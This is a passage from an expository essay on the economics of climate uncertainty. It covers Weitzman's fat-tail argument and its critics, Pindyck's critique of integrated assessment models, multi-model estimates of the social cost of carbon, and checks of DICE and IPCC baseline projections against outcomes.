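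Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Declines of more than 50 percent made up 1.1 percent of his observations. The exponent of the power law was about 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for declines of more than 70 percent. Taking 3 as a round figure, he concluded that M would be infinite only if η were at least 4. That threshold seems to be one too high, because he estimated the exponent from cumulative probabilities. If these fall by a factor of 1,000 with each tenfold drop in consumption, an η of 3 is enough to make M infinite. M would still be finite at the η of 1.5 or 2 that economists often use.

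The evidence is weakest for the worst disasters. The exponent of 2.4 has a standard error of 0.75, and Nordhaus acknowledged that the true uncertainty is larger because his ten-year periods overlap. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A collapsing country can also receive food and aid from abroad, and its people can leave. The whole world has neither option, so a global disaster might be worse than any national one.

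Nordhaus also tried to put an upper limit on climate sensitivity, using Antarctic ice records that show how carbon dioxide and temperature moved together over 400,000 years. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation exaggerates the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature. He therefore treated the sensitivity it implies as an upper bound and suggested cutting off the distribution at about 12 °C. Weitzman replied that even with such limits the damage would be almost unlimited for practical purposes, because nobody knows what 12 °C of warming would do to civilization.

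Another option is to wait, then cut emissions quickly if warming turns out to be severe. Weitzman doubted that this would work, because much of the carbon dioxide already emitted would stay in the air for centuries. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might cool the planet faster, but he thought this carried serious risks.

### Pindyck's limit on marginal utility

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) accepted that the tail might be fat but denied that this alone makes abatement more valuable. He used a deliberately simple model in which consumption is 1/(1 + T), where T is the warming in °C. Damage is far more severe than in DICE, with a 91 percent loss at 10 °C. He compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution that both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5 °C of warming.

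With η at 2, expected marginal utility is 13 for the thin tail and infinite for the fat one. Pindyck then assumed that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. An extra dollar may be extremely valuable to someone close to starvation, but its value is not infinite. Putting several limits into his equations gives the following results:

| Marginal utility stops rising at | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
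|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20 °C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13 | infinite |

If the limit is 8 °C, the thin-tailed distribution gives a stronger case for abatement than the fat-tailed one. It has less probability at the extremes but more at moderate temperatures. The chance of at least 3 °C is 22 percent under the thin-tailed distribution and 16 percent under the fat-tailed one. So Pindyck was right that a fat tail does not by itself imply a high value for abatement.

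Weitzman partly agreed. In 2011 he wrote that a fat-tailed distribution of temperatures makes little difference unless severe warming also does enormous damage. His example was the 2008 version of DICE, in which warming of 10 °C reduces output by 19 percent. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year for two centuries, such a loss leaves people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Lowering the growth rate to 1.9 percent would have the same effect, so even a fairly high chance of 10 °C would hardly change the model's optimal policy.

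But Pindyck's limit also supports Weitzman's complaint about arbitrary cutoffs. In the table, raising the limit from 8 to 20 °C hardly changes the result for the thin tail but almost doubles it for the fat one. Someone who believes the tail is fat therefore has to know where the limit is.

Pindyck's *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2012) fitted thin-tailed distributions to studies of warming and its economic impact, and let warming permanently reduce growth. Under these assumptions, society would generally be willing to pay less than 2 percent of consumption to limit warming, which would justify only moderate abatement.

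### Millner on the choice of utility function

Millner reviewed the debate and found that only objections to the utility function hold up. Other critics had argued that the theorem has no bearing on how much to spend, because M is the value of only the first unit that society transfers to the future. If society could save 5 percent of today's consumption with certainty, future consumption could never fall below 5 percent of today's level. With η at 2, the value of another unit could then be at most 1/0.05², or 400. The best amount to save is therefore finite, even though the first unit is infinitely valuable.

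Millner replied that no climate policy offers a certain transfer, because severe warming remains possible at almost any level of abatement. He used Roe and Baker's distribution and an older type of damage function, in which consumption at high temperatures is inversely proportional to the square of temperature. Expected welfare is then finite only if η is below 1.5, the value used in the 2023 draft of DICE. With a steeper damage function from Weitzman, η has to be below 1.15.

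Other critics disputed the fat tail itself. Climate sensitivity describes warming after the climate has fully adjusted, which takes much longer when sensitivity is high. In a simple model that Millner presents, warming by any given date has an upper limit, however high climate sensitivity is, and that limit grows with the square root of time. A fat tail in climate sensitivity therefore doesn't automatically mean a fat tail in warming.

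Millner thought the theorem could survive even so, because some temperature must be high enough to end all consumption. If η is at least 1, any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss of welfare infinite. In most damage functions, damage never reaches 100 percent of output, which implies that an economy would still exist at the boiling point of blood. In DICE-2023, damage is 0.003467 × T² and reaches 100 percent at 17 °C of warming, although Barrage and Nordhaus never meant the equation for such temperatures.

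The theorem's assumptions about beliefs are also open to question. Nordhaus pointed out that most knowledge of climate sensitivity comes from physics, not from a sample of past outcomes. Millner noted that another standard method of describing ignorance would make the initial probability of s fall exponentially instead of as a power. That would thin the tail but would not always make M finite. If Z follows a bell curve, expected marginal utility grows with e^(η²s²/2), which outgrows any exponential decline. A firm upper limit on s would make M finite, but someone would have to justify it.

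That leaves the utility function. Economists use the power form largely because it is easy to work with, and nothing in the theory of rational choice requires it. Millner suggested adding a constant, ν, so that marginal utility is proportional to:

(ν + C/η)^(−η)

This stays finite when consumption is zero. In an example with η at 4 and a very fat tail, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 reduced M by a factor of about 100 million. The value of ν made little difference above 1. Millner offered this as evidence against Weitzman's claim that a limit on marginal utility must produce an enormous and arbitrary number.

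But setting ν to 1 makes poverty seem surprisingly harmless. With η at 4, an extra dollar is worth only 2.4 times (1.25⁴) as much to someone with nothing as to someone with today's average consumption. A lower ν gives a more believable ratio but makes M sensitive to the choice again. Millner regarded the choice of ν as an ethical and empirical question about how society should value catastrophes. He also showed that even if every individual's utility has a lower limit, the total across many people may not, because a few extremely cautious people can dominate it.

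### Where to cut off the tail

These objections remove the infinity, or at least the need to take it literally. Weitzman's point about cutoffs survives them, and a simple case with finite numbers is enough to show it. Suppose there is a chance, q, of a catastrophe that ends civilization, and that society values its survival at V times a year's consumption. With Weitzman's utility function, an η of 2 and no discounting, the largest share of consumption that society would give up to remove the risk is:

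qV / (1 + qV)

Weitzman gave the example of a 0.5 percent chance and a V of 1,000, which makes the share 83 percent. Other values give very different answers:

| Chance of catastrophe | V = 100 | V = 1,000 | V = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Economists can estimate V for individuals from evidence such as the wages people demand for dangerous work, but they have no comparable evidence for civilization. In 2011 Weitzman used the individual figure anyway, taking a VSL of $10 million and an income of $50,000 a year. He assumed that 10 °C of warming would end humanity and that a greenhouse gas concentration of 800 parts per million would carry a 1 in 20 chance of that much warming. On these assumptions, each person should be willing to pay about ten years' income to avoid the risk. He warned that the calculation had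 serious flaws. Discounting would lower the figure, and counting the loss of all future generations would raise it.

The chance of catastrophe is just as uncertain. More research can narrow the estimated range of climate sensitivity, but it cannot supply the missing data on damage at high temperatures. A modeler who leaves out warming above 6 °C in effect assumes that the rest of the tail does not matter.

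Weitzman concluded that policy should lean toward deeper cuts in emissions than the standard models recommend. He argued that if a fat and a thin tail seem equally plausible, the fat one should count for more, because ignoring it could be disastrous. He compared the decision to buying fire insurance when two advisers disagree about whether the house needs it. The comparison supports buying some insurance, but the right amount depends on q and V. Weitzman gave no figure for the extra cuts. He advised economists to publish results for many assumptions about extreme warming and to tell policymakers how much the results depend on them.

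## Reporting uncertainty and the modeler's freedom

A modeler can follow Weitzman's advice by using Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from assumed probability distributions. This gives a range of estimates for the SCC instead of a single figure. Pindyck argued that such a range is worthless if nobody knows the right equations. Researchers can now use several large studies to check how much the equations matter.

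### Pindyck's case against the models

In 2013 Pindyck wrote that modelers can use IAMs to get "almost any result one desires", because they can defend very different discount rates and damage functions as reasonable. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he said that his earlier verdict, "close to useless", had been generous. He thought a modeler could probably get an SCC anywhere from a few dollars to several hundred dollars a ton from any of the US government's three models, just by changing the discount rate. The DICE-2023 results for different discount rates largely support this.

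His other complaint was that a computer model makes a personal opinion look like a scientific finding. He thought the public had trusted *The Limits to Growth* partly because solving its equations required a computer. He thought better of IAMs because their builders try to use sound climate science and economics, but he accused them of overselling their results.

Some modelers replied that they could represent their ignorance with probability distributions. Pindyck answered that nobody knows the right distributions either. He had earlier compared three plausible distributions of future warming with the same mean and variance, and they implied very different amounts that society should pay to prevent the warming. Drawing inputs from a distribution also doesn't help if the equation itself has the wrong form.

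The damage function in DICE-2023 can illustrate how varying a parameter may miss uncertainty about the form of an equation. Suppose a modeler treats the loss at 3 °C as normally distributed, with a mean of 3.12 percent of output and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Then 90 percent of the runs have a loss between 1.5 and 4.8 percent at 3 °C. Because damage rises with the square of temperature in every run, the same runs have a loss between 5.9 and 19.1 percent at 6 °C. But if damage actually rises with the cube of temperature, the central estimate at 6 °C is 25 percent, which fewer than 1 run in 1,000 would reach. With the fourth power, it is 50 percent, which effectively no run would reach.

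The modeler could also choose the exponent at random. If the square, the cube and the fourth power are equally likely, the average loss at 6 °C is 29 percent. If the square has an 80 percent chance and the others 10 percent each, the average is 17 percent. The range now includes the worse possibilities, which is an improvement, but the average depends on weights that no evidence supports.

### An estimate from expert opinion

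Pindyck proposed asking experts directly about catastrophe. He compared the problem to judging the risk of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Analysts had no data or models that could give a reliable probability, but plausible figures still helped them judge the value of arms control. For climate change, experts would estimate the chance of a catastrophic loss of output, whatever its exact cause, and the cut in emissions that would prevent it. The SCC is then roughly:

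SCC = B / ΔE

B is the present value of avoiding the catastrophe, and ΔE is the total cut in emissions. As an illustration, Pindyck supposed that 50 years from now there is a 20 percent chance of a 10 percent drop in GDP, a 10 percent chance of a 30 percent drop, and a 5 percent chance of a 50 percent drop. The expected loss is:

(0.2 × 10%) + (0.1 × 30%) + (0.05 × 50%) = 7.5%

A few more assumptions turn this into dollars. Suppose that the loss is permanent once it begins, that output is $130 trillion today and grows by 2 percent a year, and that preventing the loss means cutting 40 billion tons a year for 50 years, or 2,000 billion tons in all. At a discount rate of 4 percent:

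B = 7.5% × $130 trillion × e^(−0.02 × 50) / 0.02 = about $179 trillion

SCC = $179 trillion / 2,000 billion tons = about $90

The 0.02 is the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. Lowering the discount rate from 5 to 3 percent raises the SCC from $36 to $296, a factor of eight. In DICE-2023, the same change raises the SCC by a factor of less than three. The simple method is more sensitive here because all of the harm is at least 50 years away. Pindyck acknowledged that the discount rate would still matter and suggested using several.

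The result also depends on ΔE. If half the cut were enough to prevent the catastrophe, the SCC would double. The ratio averages the harm over all the tons avoided, but a regulator usually wants to know the harm from one more ton. The two could differ greatly if catastrophe begins at some threshold.

Pindyck (2019), in *The social cost of carbon revisited*, surveyed experts on the probabilities of different economic outcomes and argued that the resulting average SCC can be a useful guide for policy. Howard and Sylvan (2016) had suggested a compromise in which expert opinion would be used to calibrate IAMs rather than replace them.

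Pindyck was open to a carbon tax at the government's $21 or $33 a ton, although those figures came from the models he rejected. He thought the tax would at least establish that emissions have a cost, and governments could adjust it as economists learned more.

### Six models with the same inputs

In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2018), Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues tested whether uncertainty comes mainly from the inputs or from differences between models. They gave six IAMs the same distributions for population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity. The largest models are too slow for thousands of runs, so each modeling team ran 125 combinations of inputs, using five values of each. The researchers then fitted a simple equation to each model's results and used it in place of the model for a million random draws.

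Only three of the six models estimate damage and therefore an SCC. The table gives medians, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in parentheses.

| Model | Warming in 2100 | SCC for 2020, in 2005 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | 3.8 °C (2.3–5.9) | $18 ($5–$51) |
| FUND | 3.6 °C (2.6–5.1) | $2 ($0.40–$7) |
| WITCH | 3.7 °C (2.6–5.0) | $15 ($9–$24) |
| GCAM | 3.9 °C (2.4–5.8) | none |
| IGSM | 3.6 °C (2.3–5.0) | none |
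| MERGE | 4.2 °C (2.9–6.2) | none |

The SCC figures are low mainly because the models used discount rates averaging about 4.5 percent.

Uncertainty about warming comes much more from the inputs than from the choice of model. The standard deviation between the models' averages is only 26 percent of the total standard deviation, so differences between models account for about 7 percent of the variance. The IPCC and others often judge uncertainty by comparing the central projections of several models, which would understate the uncertainty about warming in 2100 almost fourfold. The close agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that modelers have compared their baselines so often that they have revised them to match.

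For the SCC the result is nearly the opposite. The standard deviation of the models' averages is 80 percent of the total standard deviation, so differences between models account for about 64 percent of the variance. In FUND, 99 percent of a million results are at or below about $10, while the median in DICE is $18. Gillingham and colleagues attribute FUND's low figures to its damage function. They did not vary damage within each model, because half of the models did not include it, so the simulation left out one of the main sources of disagreement.

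This supports Pindyck's point that random inputs can't make up for not knowing the equations. But it contradicts his claim that the choice of model hardly matters once economists settle on a discount rate.

The study also found that productivity growth affects the results more than the other two inputs. Widening its distribution by 1 percent widens the distribution of warming in 2100 by 0.57 percent, compared with 0.39 percent for climate sensitivity and 0.05 percent for population. Small differences in growth compound over 90 years into very different economies and emissions. The distribution for productivity growth came from a survey with only 13 complete answers. It was also wider than the researchers had expected, and their 125 runs reached only its 83rd percentile, so the fitted equations had to extrapolate beyond that. When they checked the method against a million runs of the full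 FUND model, most results agreed closely, but the standard deviation of damage was off by 44 percent.

### The GIVE model

The Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator, or GIVE, also includes uncertainty about damage. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, ran it 10,000 times. Each run had its own path of population, economic growth and emissions, its own climate response, and its own damage parameters for crops and deaths. The discount rate followed the Ramsey rule within each run, so it was lower in runs where the economy grew slowly.

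| Near-term discount rate | Mean SCC | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $80 | $12–$197 |
| 2.5% | $118 | $23–$280 |
| 2% (preferred) | $185 | $44–$413 |
| 1.5% | $308 | $94–$626 |

Rennert and colleagues also traced the steps from an older model, DICE-2016, to their own. DICE-2016 gave $44 (all figures are in 2020 dollars). Replacing everything except its damage function, and using a near-term discount rate of 3 percent, raised the figure to $59. New damage functions raised it to $80, and lowering the discount rate to 2 percent raised it to $185. The lower rate accounts for 74 percent of the total increase.

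GIVE adds up damage from four sources. Deaths from heat and cold contribute $90 of the $185, agriculture $84, energy for buildings $9 and sea-level rise $2. The estimate for agriculture alone ranges from a benefit of $23 to a cost of $263. The range includes a benefit because warmer weather and extra carbon dioxide might help some crops.

These figures weaken Pindyck's claim that, unless the discount rate is very low, only a catastrophe could produce a high SCC. At 3 percent, the rate the US government used for its central figure, the SCC in GIVE is still $80 a ton, mostly from deaths and poorer harvests. The mean includes some unlikely, severe outcomes, but the model doesn't include a general economic collapse.

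But the range covers only what the researchers allowed to vary. For deaths they used this equation:

extra deaths = β × warming × deaths from all causes

Each run uses a different β for each of ten regions, but deaths rise linearly with temperature in all 10,000 runs. If each extra degree kills more people than the last, more runs won't show it. The value of each death avoided also follows a fixed rule. It is about $10 million in the United States and proportional to income elsewhere, so a death in a country a tenth as rich counts for a tenth as much. The published range includes no alternative for readers who reject that rule on ethical grounds.

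Rennert and colleagues tried replacing all four damage estimates with two global damage functions from surveys of the literature, and the mean SCC changed by between −18 and +11 percent. That is reassuring for moderate warming. In GIVE's median projection, emissions fall to 17 billion tons a year by 2100, whereas they rise to 76 billion in the DICE-2023 baseline, so very high temperatures probably have less influence on the result. The model also leaves out biodiversity, labor productivity, conflict, migration and most tipping points, so Rennert and colleagues consider their estimate conservative.

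### Combining the published estimates

Researchers can also vary the model's structure by drawing on the many versions economists have already published. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates of that cost from 147 studies. For a ton emitted around 2020, the mean was $132, far above the median of $39, because a minority of the estimates are extremely high.

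The discount rate accounted for 25 percent of the explained variation within studies. The choice of model, together with allowances for model uncertainty, accounted for another 24 percent, and whether warming slows economic growth accounted for 13 percent.

They also surveyed the 176 researchers who wrote these studies; 68 replied, 48 of them completely. On average, those 48 thought the mean published estimate was $60 and gave $142 as their own best estimate. They attributed about two thirds of the gap to features that most models lack, such as tipping points and natural goods that money can't fully replace. The published mean was more than twice what they thought, which is a reason not to rely on expert opinion alone. They may have been thinking of the official US figure of around $50, or may not have known the papers with the highest estimates.

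Moore and colleagues then used a random forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly sorts the published estimates into groups with similar features. They used it to predict values for about 1,800 combinations of model features and discount rates, chosen to match what experts recommend. The resulting distribution had a mean of $283, a median of $185 and a 5–95 percent range of $32 to $874.

This is a better answer to Pindyck than an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, since the equations vary along with the inputs. It still depends on opinion, because the weights come from the survey. The replies implied an average probability of 58 to 69 percent that each of nine new features should appear in a model, and some of the experts had probably introduced the features they were rating. The method of combining the estimates matters even more. When the team used a regression instead of the random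 forest, the mean was $633. Economists have rarely or never built models with some combinations of these features, and a random forest can't predict how those features would interact.

Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, used a much larger collection of 14,152 estimates from 446 papers. He criticized Moore and colleagues for omitting books and reports, and considered random forests poorly suited to extrapolation. Without changing the structure of the models, he estimated how the SCC responds to δ, η and the damage from 2.5 °C of warming, then replaced the values used in the SCC literature with those from expert surveys and other research. He too found the published figures too low, but only by about $29 per ton of carbon, or $8 per ton of carbon dioxide, in the middle of the distribution. Most of the increase that Moore and colleagues found must therefore come from something other than these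 three values, and changes in model structure are an obvious candidate.

Both methods start from economists' published estimates. Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, warned that publication and citation bias may have pushed those estimates up, and that a fairly small network of authors dominates the literature. Correcting the inputs would not remove such a bias.

### When the best policy is less sensitive than the SCC

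Governments that set a temperature target need to know how much warming is worth preventing, and the answer may vary less than the SCC does. Glanemann, Willner and Levermann (2020), in *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, changed the damage function in DICE-2013 to match the work of Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, in which warming affects economic growth. In the original model, holding warming to 2 °C cost far more than it saved. With the new damage function, the best level of warming for 2100 was about 2 °C if climate sensitivity was 2.9 °C, and 2.4 °C if it was 4 °C.

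They also fitted 1,000 damage functions to random resamples of the historical data. At a climate sensitivity of 2.9 °C, the median best temperature was 2.1 °C, with a likely range of 1.8 to 3 °C. The range is fairly narrow because abatement costs rise steeply as the target approaches today's temperature. Once estimated damage is high enough to justify a target near 2 °C, a higher estimate lowers the target only slightly.

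A policy can therefore be fairly robust even when the SCC is not. But all 1,000 functions are based on the assumption that the historical link between temperature and growth will continue in a hotter world. Glanemann and colleagues acknowledge that it might not, and resampling the same data can't test whether it will. Glanemann and colleagues also ruled out large-scale removal of carbon dioxide this century, which makes low temperatures harder to reach.

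*On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* reports that if a government has already fixed a total budget for emissions, uncertainty about the cost of abatement contributes by far the most to the variance of the best carbon price, especially in later decades.

### The case for an explicit model

Pindyck expected other economists, including Gilbert Metcalf, James Stock and John Weyant, to find his verdict too harsh, and he set out the arguments for using IAMs. All models simplify, and a problem with so many interacting parts especially needs one. People who decide without a model still make assumptions about damage, growth and the discount rate, but others can't examine assumptions that are never stated, so even a very imperfect model might be better than none.

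GIVE is good evidence for this argument. A reader who thinks the discount rate should be 3 percent can see that the SCC becomes $80. If an expert only says that the SCC is $185, the reader cannot make that correction. Without a comparison of models, it would also be hard to tell that uncertainty about productivity growth matters more for warming in 2100 than uncertainty about climate sensitivity. Even Pindyck's method needs an estimate of the emissions cut that would prevent a catastrophe, and he accepted that some experts would rely on IAMs for their answers.

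Pindyck replied that an IAM is already expert opinion, with the modeler as the expert, and that this is hard to see in a large model because few people can follow its equations. He didn't object to small models as teaching tools, and praised the early versions of DICE for helping economists understand how the parts fit together. His complaint applies most to large, poorly documented models, and less when modelers publish their code and show how each assumption affects the result.

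Whether a wide range of SCC estimates helps a regulator decide on a rule depends on what the rule costs. Pindyck's proposed starting tax of $33, about $41 in 2020 dollars, is below even the 5th percentile of GIVE's preferred estimates. A regulator who accepts the model and its discount rate can therefore approve a rule that costs $41 a ton without knowing the SCC precisely. Whether a rule that costs $100 a ton passes depends on the discount rate, which more runs of the model would not settle. The rule passes against the mean of $185 at 2 percent but fails against the mean of $80 at 3 percent.

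The average can also depend heavily on a few extreme results. A rule that costs $200 a ton passes a cost-benefit test that uses the mean of $283 from Moore and colleagues. But their median is $185, so the rule costs more than the harm it prevents in more than half of their distribution. It passes because of the high estimates, which depend most on disputed assumptions such as lasting damage to economic growth.

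Pindyck is therefore right that a wider range does not by itself answer an objection about structure. But explicit models at least let people find out which part of the structure matters, as their defenders argue. This works best when modelers publish separate results for each damage function and discount rate. In the comparison by Gillingham and colleagues, the three median SCCs average about $12, but a reader who saw only that average would not know that the DICE figure is about nine times the FUND figure.

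## Checking the models against what happened

Comparing models with one another shows how much they disagree, but not which is right. The first version of DICE dates from 1992, so economists can now compare its early projections with what happened.

### A forecast of 2015

Nordhaus (2018), in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, reran the original program, which used data from the mid-1980s. The program's projections for 2015 were therefore forecasts about 30 years ahead.

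| World in 2015 | DICE-1992 | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 6.9 billion | 7.4 billion | −7% |
| Output, 2010 dollars | $77.6 trillion | $105.0 trillion | −26% |
| Carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output | 0.607 tons | 0.350 tons | +73% |
| Industrial carbon dioxide emissions | 42.3 billion tons | 35.7 billion tons | +18% |
| Carbon dioxide in the air, parts per million | 399 | 400 | 0% |
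| Extra heat trapped, watts per square meter | 3.04 | 2.46 | +24% |
| Warming | 1.16 °C | 0.85 °C | +36% |

In their 2023 draft, Barrage and Nordhaus assessed the same model differently. They called its projections of carbon dioxide and temperature "remarkably reliable" and its emissions projections "only middling". Their table lists forecast warming of 1.17 °C and actual warming of 1.15 °C. The forecast had hardly changed since the 2018 paper, but the figure for actual warming was 0.3 °C higher than in that paper, probably because the draft measures warming from 1765 and the earlier paper used a later starting point.

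The starting point also affects whether the forecast was right for the right reasons. DICE-1992 overestimated the heat that greenhouse gases would trap, largely because the Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, more effectively than the model assumed. If the starting point gives 0.85 °C of observed warming, that mistake explains most of the temperature error. If it gives 1.15 °C, the model also had too weak a response to trapped heat (0.38 °C per watt instead of 0.47), and the two errors canceled. DICE measures trapped heat from the eighteenth century, so 1.15 °C is the more consistent comparison, and it is more likely that the errors canceled.

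Forecasting carbon dioxide was an easier test than it looks, because about 340 of the 400 parts per million were already in the air in 1980. The test also didn't reveal a serious fault in the model's carbon cycle. When Nordhaus replaced the 1992 carbon cycle with the one from DICE-2016, the concentration in 2015 changed by only 2 percent, but the projection for 2100 rose by 34 percent. So a model can forecast accurately over 30 years even if its equations produce large errors over a century.

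### The output "disaster"

Barrage and Nordhaus called the history of output projections "a complete disaster". In their table, DICE-1992 projected output of $41.9 trillion for 2015, while the actual figure was $118.3 trillion. They attribute much of the gap to a change in units. The 1992 model converted each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. Later versions adjust for purchasing power, which raises the figures for poor countries because a dollar buys more there.

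Part of the gap also looks like a mistake in adjusting for inflation. The original forecast was $38.8 trillion in 1989 dollars. In 2018 Nordhaus doubled it to $77.6 trillion to allow for both inflation up to 2010 and the new unit. The draft's figures fit a different calculation:

1992 forecast: $38.8 trillion × 1.08 = $41.9 trillion

DICE-2016 figure: $105.0 trillion × 1.08 = $113.4 trillion

The first line starts from 1989 dollars and the second from 2010 dollars, so the draft seems to have left out two decades of inflation. US prices alone rose by 57 percent in that time. Doubling the 1992 forecast first, as the 2018 paper does, gives about $84 trillion, which is 29 percent too low instead of 65 percent.

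The change of unit also explains some of the apparent luck in the emissions forecast. Forecast output was too low and forecast emissions per dollar were too high, so the errors offset each other. But part of that offset is only an accounting effect, because counting more dollars of output automatically lowers emissions per dollar.

The projections for 2100 changed far more. DICE-1992 projected that output per person would grow by less than 1 percent a year over the rest of the century, while DICE-2016 projected nearly 2 percent. As a result, projected world output in 2100 rose from $219 trillion to $816 trillion in 2010 dollars, and nobody yet knows which figure is closer. In 1973 Nordhaus had criticized Forrester for leaving out technical progress. DICE-1992 included it but assumed that it would slow sharply after 2025, an outlook that Barrage and Nordhaus now compare to *The Limits to Growth*.

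### Why the social cost of carbon rose

Nordhaus did not calculate an SCC in 1992, so any figure for that model comes from running it again. The 2023 draft gives $18 per ton, compared with $61 in the new model, both in 2019 dollars. But the 2018 paper gives only $4.54 for a ton emitted in 2015, in 2010 dollars, compared with $31 in DICE-2016. Neither paper explains the difference. It could be another confusion of units, because converting $4.54 to a price per ton of carbon and applying the same 8 percent adjustment gives $18:

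$4.54 × 3.67 × 1.08 = $18

If so, the SCC rose about twelvefold between 1992 and 2023, not threefold.

To explain the increase up to 2016, Nordhaus converted the old model into the new one step by step and recorded how much each step changed the SCC. The last column roughly groups the reasons.

| Change | Effect on the SCC for 2015 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon cycle | +66% | Better science |
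| Damage function | +59% | New studies and judgment |
| δ and η | +47% | Choice |
| Starting level of output | +36% | Mostly the change of unit |
| Productivity growth | +15% | New outlook |
| Climate equations | +10% | Better science |
| Emissions per dollar of output | −9% | New data and the change of unit |
| Everything else | +12% | Mixed |

Together, the effects raise the social cost of carbon (SCC) by a factor of 6.8. Without the new discounting parameters, δ and η, the SCC in DICE-2016 would have been about $21 instead of $31, so most of the increase came from other changes. New evidence about the climate accounts for a factor of about 1.8. The damage function is harder to classify, since Nordhaus admits that the original was "cobbled together" from very rudimentary information.

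Barrage and Nordhaus have postponed a similar breakdown of the changes since 2016. Their reasons for the changes were also mixed, and included a new study of tipping points, their own judgment about missing damage, and lower market interest rates.

The model's optimal warming has also fallen. The draft put the optimum for 2100 at 2.7 °C, which its abstract describes as significantly lower than before, and the published version put it at 2.6 °C. In the draft, lowering the constant discount rate from 5 percent to 1 percent reduces the optimum from 3.0 °C to 1.9 °C. Tripling the damage while keeping the standard discounting also gives 1.9 °C, so a lower optimum alone doesn't show that scientists have found warming to be more dangerous.

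Nordhaus also checked whether the revisions were larger than the model's stated uncertainty. Between 1992 and 2017, projected output in 2100 moved by 1.03 standard deviations, projected temperature by 1.22, and the SCC for 2015 by 0.93. This is mildly reassuring, but he estimated those standard deviations in 2008 and later, when he already knew about many of the revisions. The 1992 estimate of the SCC lies outside the 90 percent range of $6 to $93 that he calculated for DICE-2016. Comparing models would not have warned researchers of the revisions either, since early estimates from PAGE and FUND were close to the one from DICE-1992.

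### Emissions and solar power in the process models

The detailed process models have mostly erred in the other direction, by projecting too much growth. Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, compared the models' baselines with data for 2005 to 2017. Emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83 percent of the baselines in the IPCC's 2014 report and 73 percent of those prepared for the next one.

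To find the cause, they split emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × output per person × energy per dollar × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

The population projections were accurate, and energy use per dollar of output was about right globally. Most of the error came from output per person. The recession of 2008 and 2009 explains nearly all of this error in rich countries and a significant part in the former Soviet Union, but little in other regions. In developing regions the models overestimated growth by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points a year, and Burgess and colleagues point to events such as the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis.

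These baselines assume no climate policy, so real emissions may have been lower partly because governments acted. Policy might explain the cleaner energy, but it hardly explains the slower economic growth. A better defense of the baselines is that twelve years is a short test of a century-long projection. Burgess and colleagues accept that growth could catch up by 2100, though they consider this unlikely by 2040.

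For the years after 2020, energy itself matters more. In the high-emission baselines, coal use per person rises several-fold by 2100, while the International Energy Agency projected in 2019 that it would fall even under existing policies. They differ partly because the baselines substantially overestimated the cost of solar power relative to coal. The agency's projections are an imperfect benchmark, since it too had underestimated the growth of solar and wind power and the decline of coal.

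The history of solar power helps explain why modelers found its cost hard to project. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that Bell Labs and the US Department of Energy did the early research, German and Japanese subsidies then paid for wider use, and huge Chinese investment lowered costs further. Costs fell partly because governments and firms built more. A model with a fixed schedule for technical progress, such as DICE, cannot reproduce that process.

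### The dispute over the highest-emission scenario

RCP8.5 is a scenario from 2011 in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square meter by 2100. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use rises fivefold. Its designers chose it from around the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios then available, but many researchers presented it as "business as usual".

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the RCP8.5 scenario. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario in 2020, projecting that total emissions up to 2050 would stay closer to RCP8.5 than to the main alternatives. Burgess and colleagues objected that this result depended on land-use emissions far higher than in any of the newer scenarios to make up for a shortfall in fossil fuel emissions.

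In April 2026 the scenario modelers themselves stopped including emissions that high. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) called them "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. President Trump took this as an admission that the projections had been wrong. Others said the scenario had never been plausible, so dropping it was not a sign of progress.

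Hausfather and colleagues argue that critics of RCP8.5 and those who see progress both have a point. The average baseline in the IPCC's latest database leads to about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, and a preliminary version of the new current-policies scenario leads to 2.8 °C. They therefore credit policy and technology with about 0.7 °C of avoided warming, not the 1.7 °C that a comparison with RCP8.5 would suggest. They add that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, so even the smaller figure depends on the models' baselines.

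The usual reply to such scoring is that scenarios are not forecasts. Van Vuuren and colleagues define them as plausible descriptions of the future and decline to give probabilities, because these would require subjective judgments on which researchers disagree. This is a fair answer to anyone who faults a deliberately extreme scenario for not coming true. But Van Vuuren and colleagues also define "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood, which is a rough judgment of probability. Burgess and colleagues more usefully distinguish scenarios for exploring extremes from scenarios for guiding policy, and require only the latter to be realistic.

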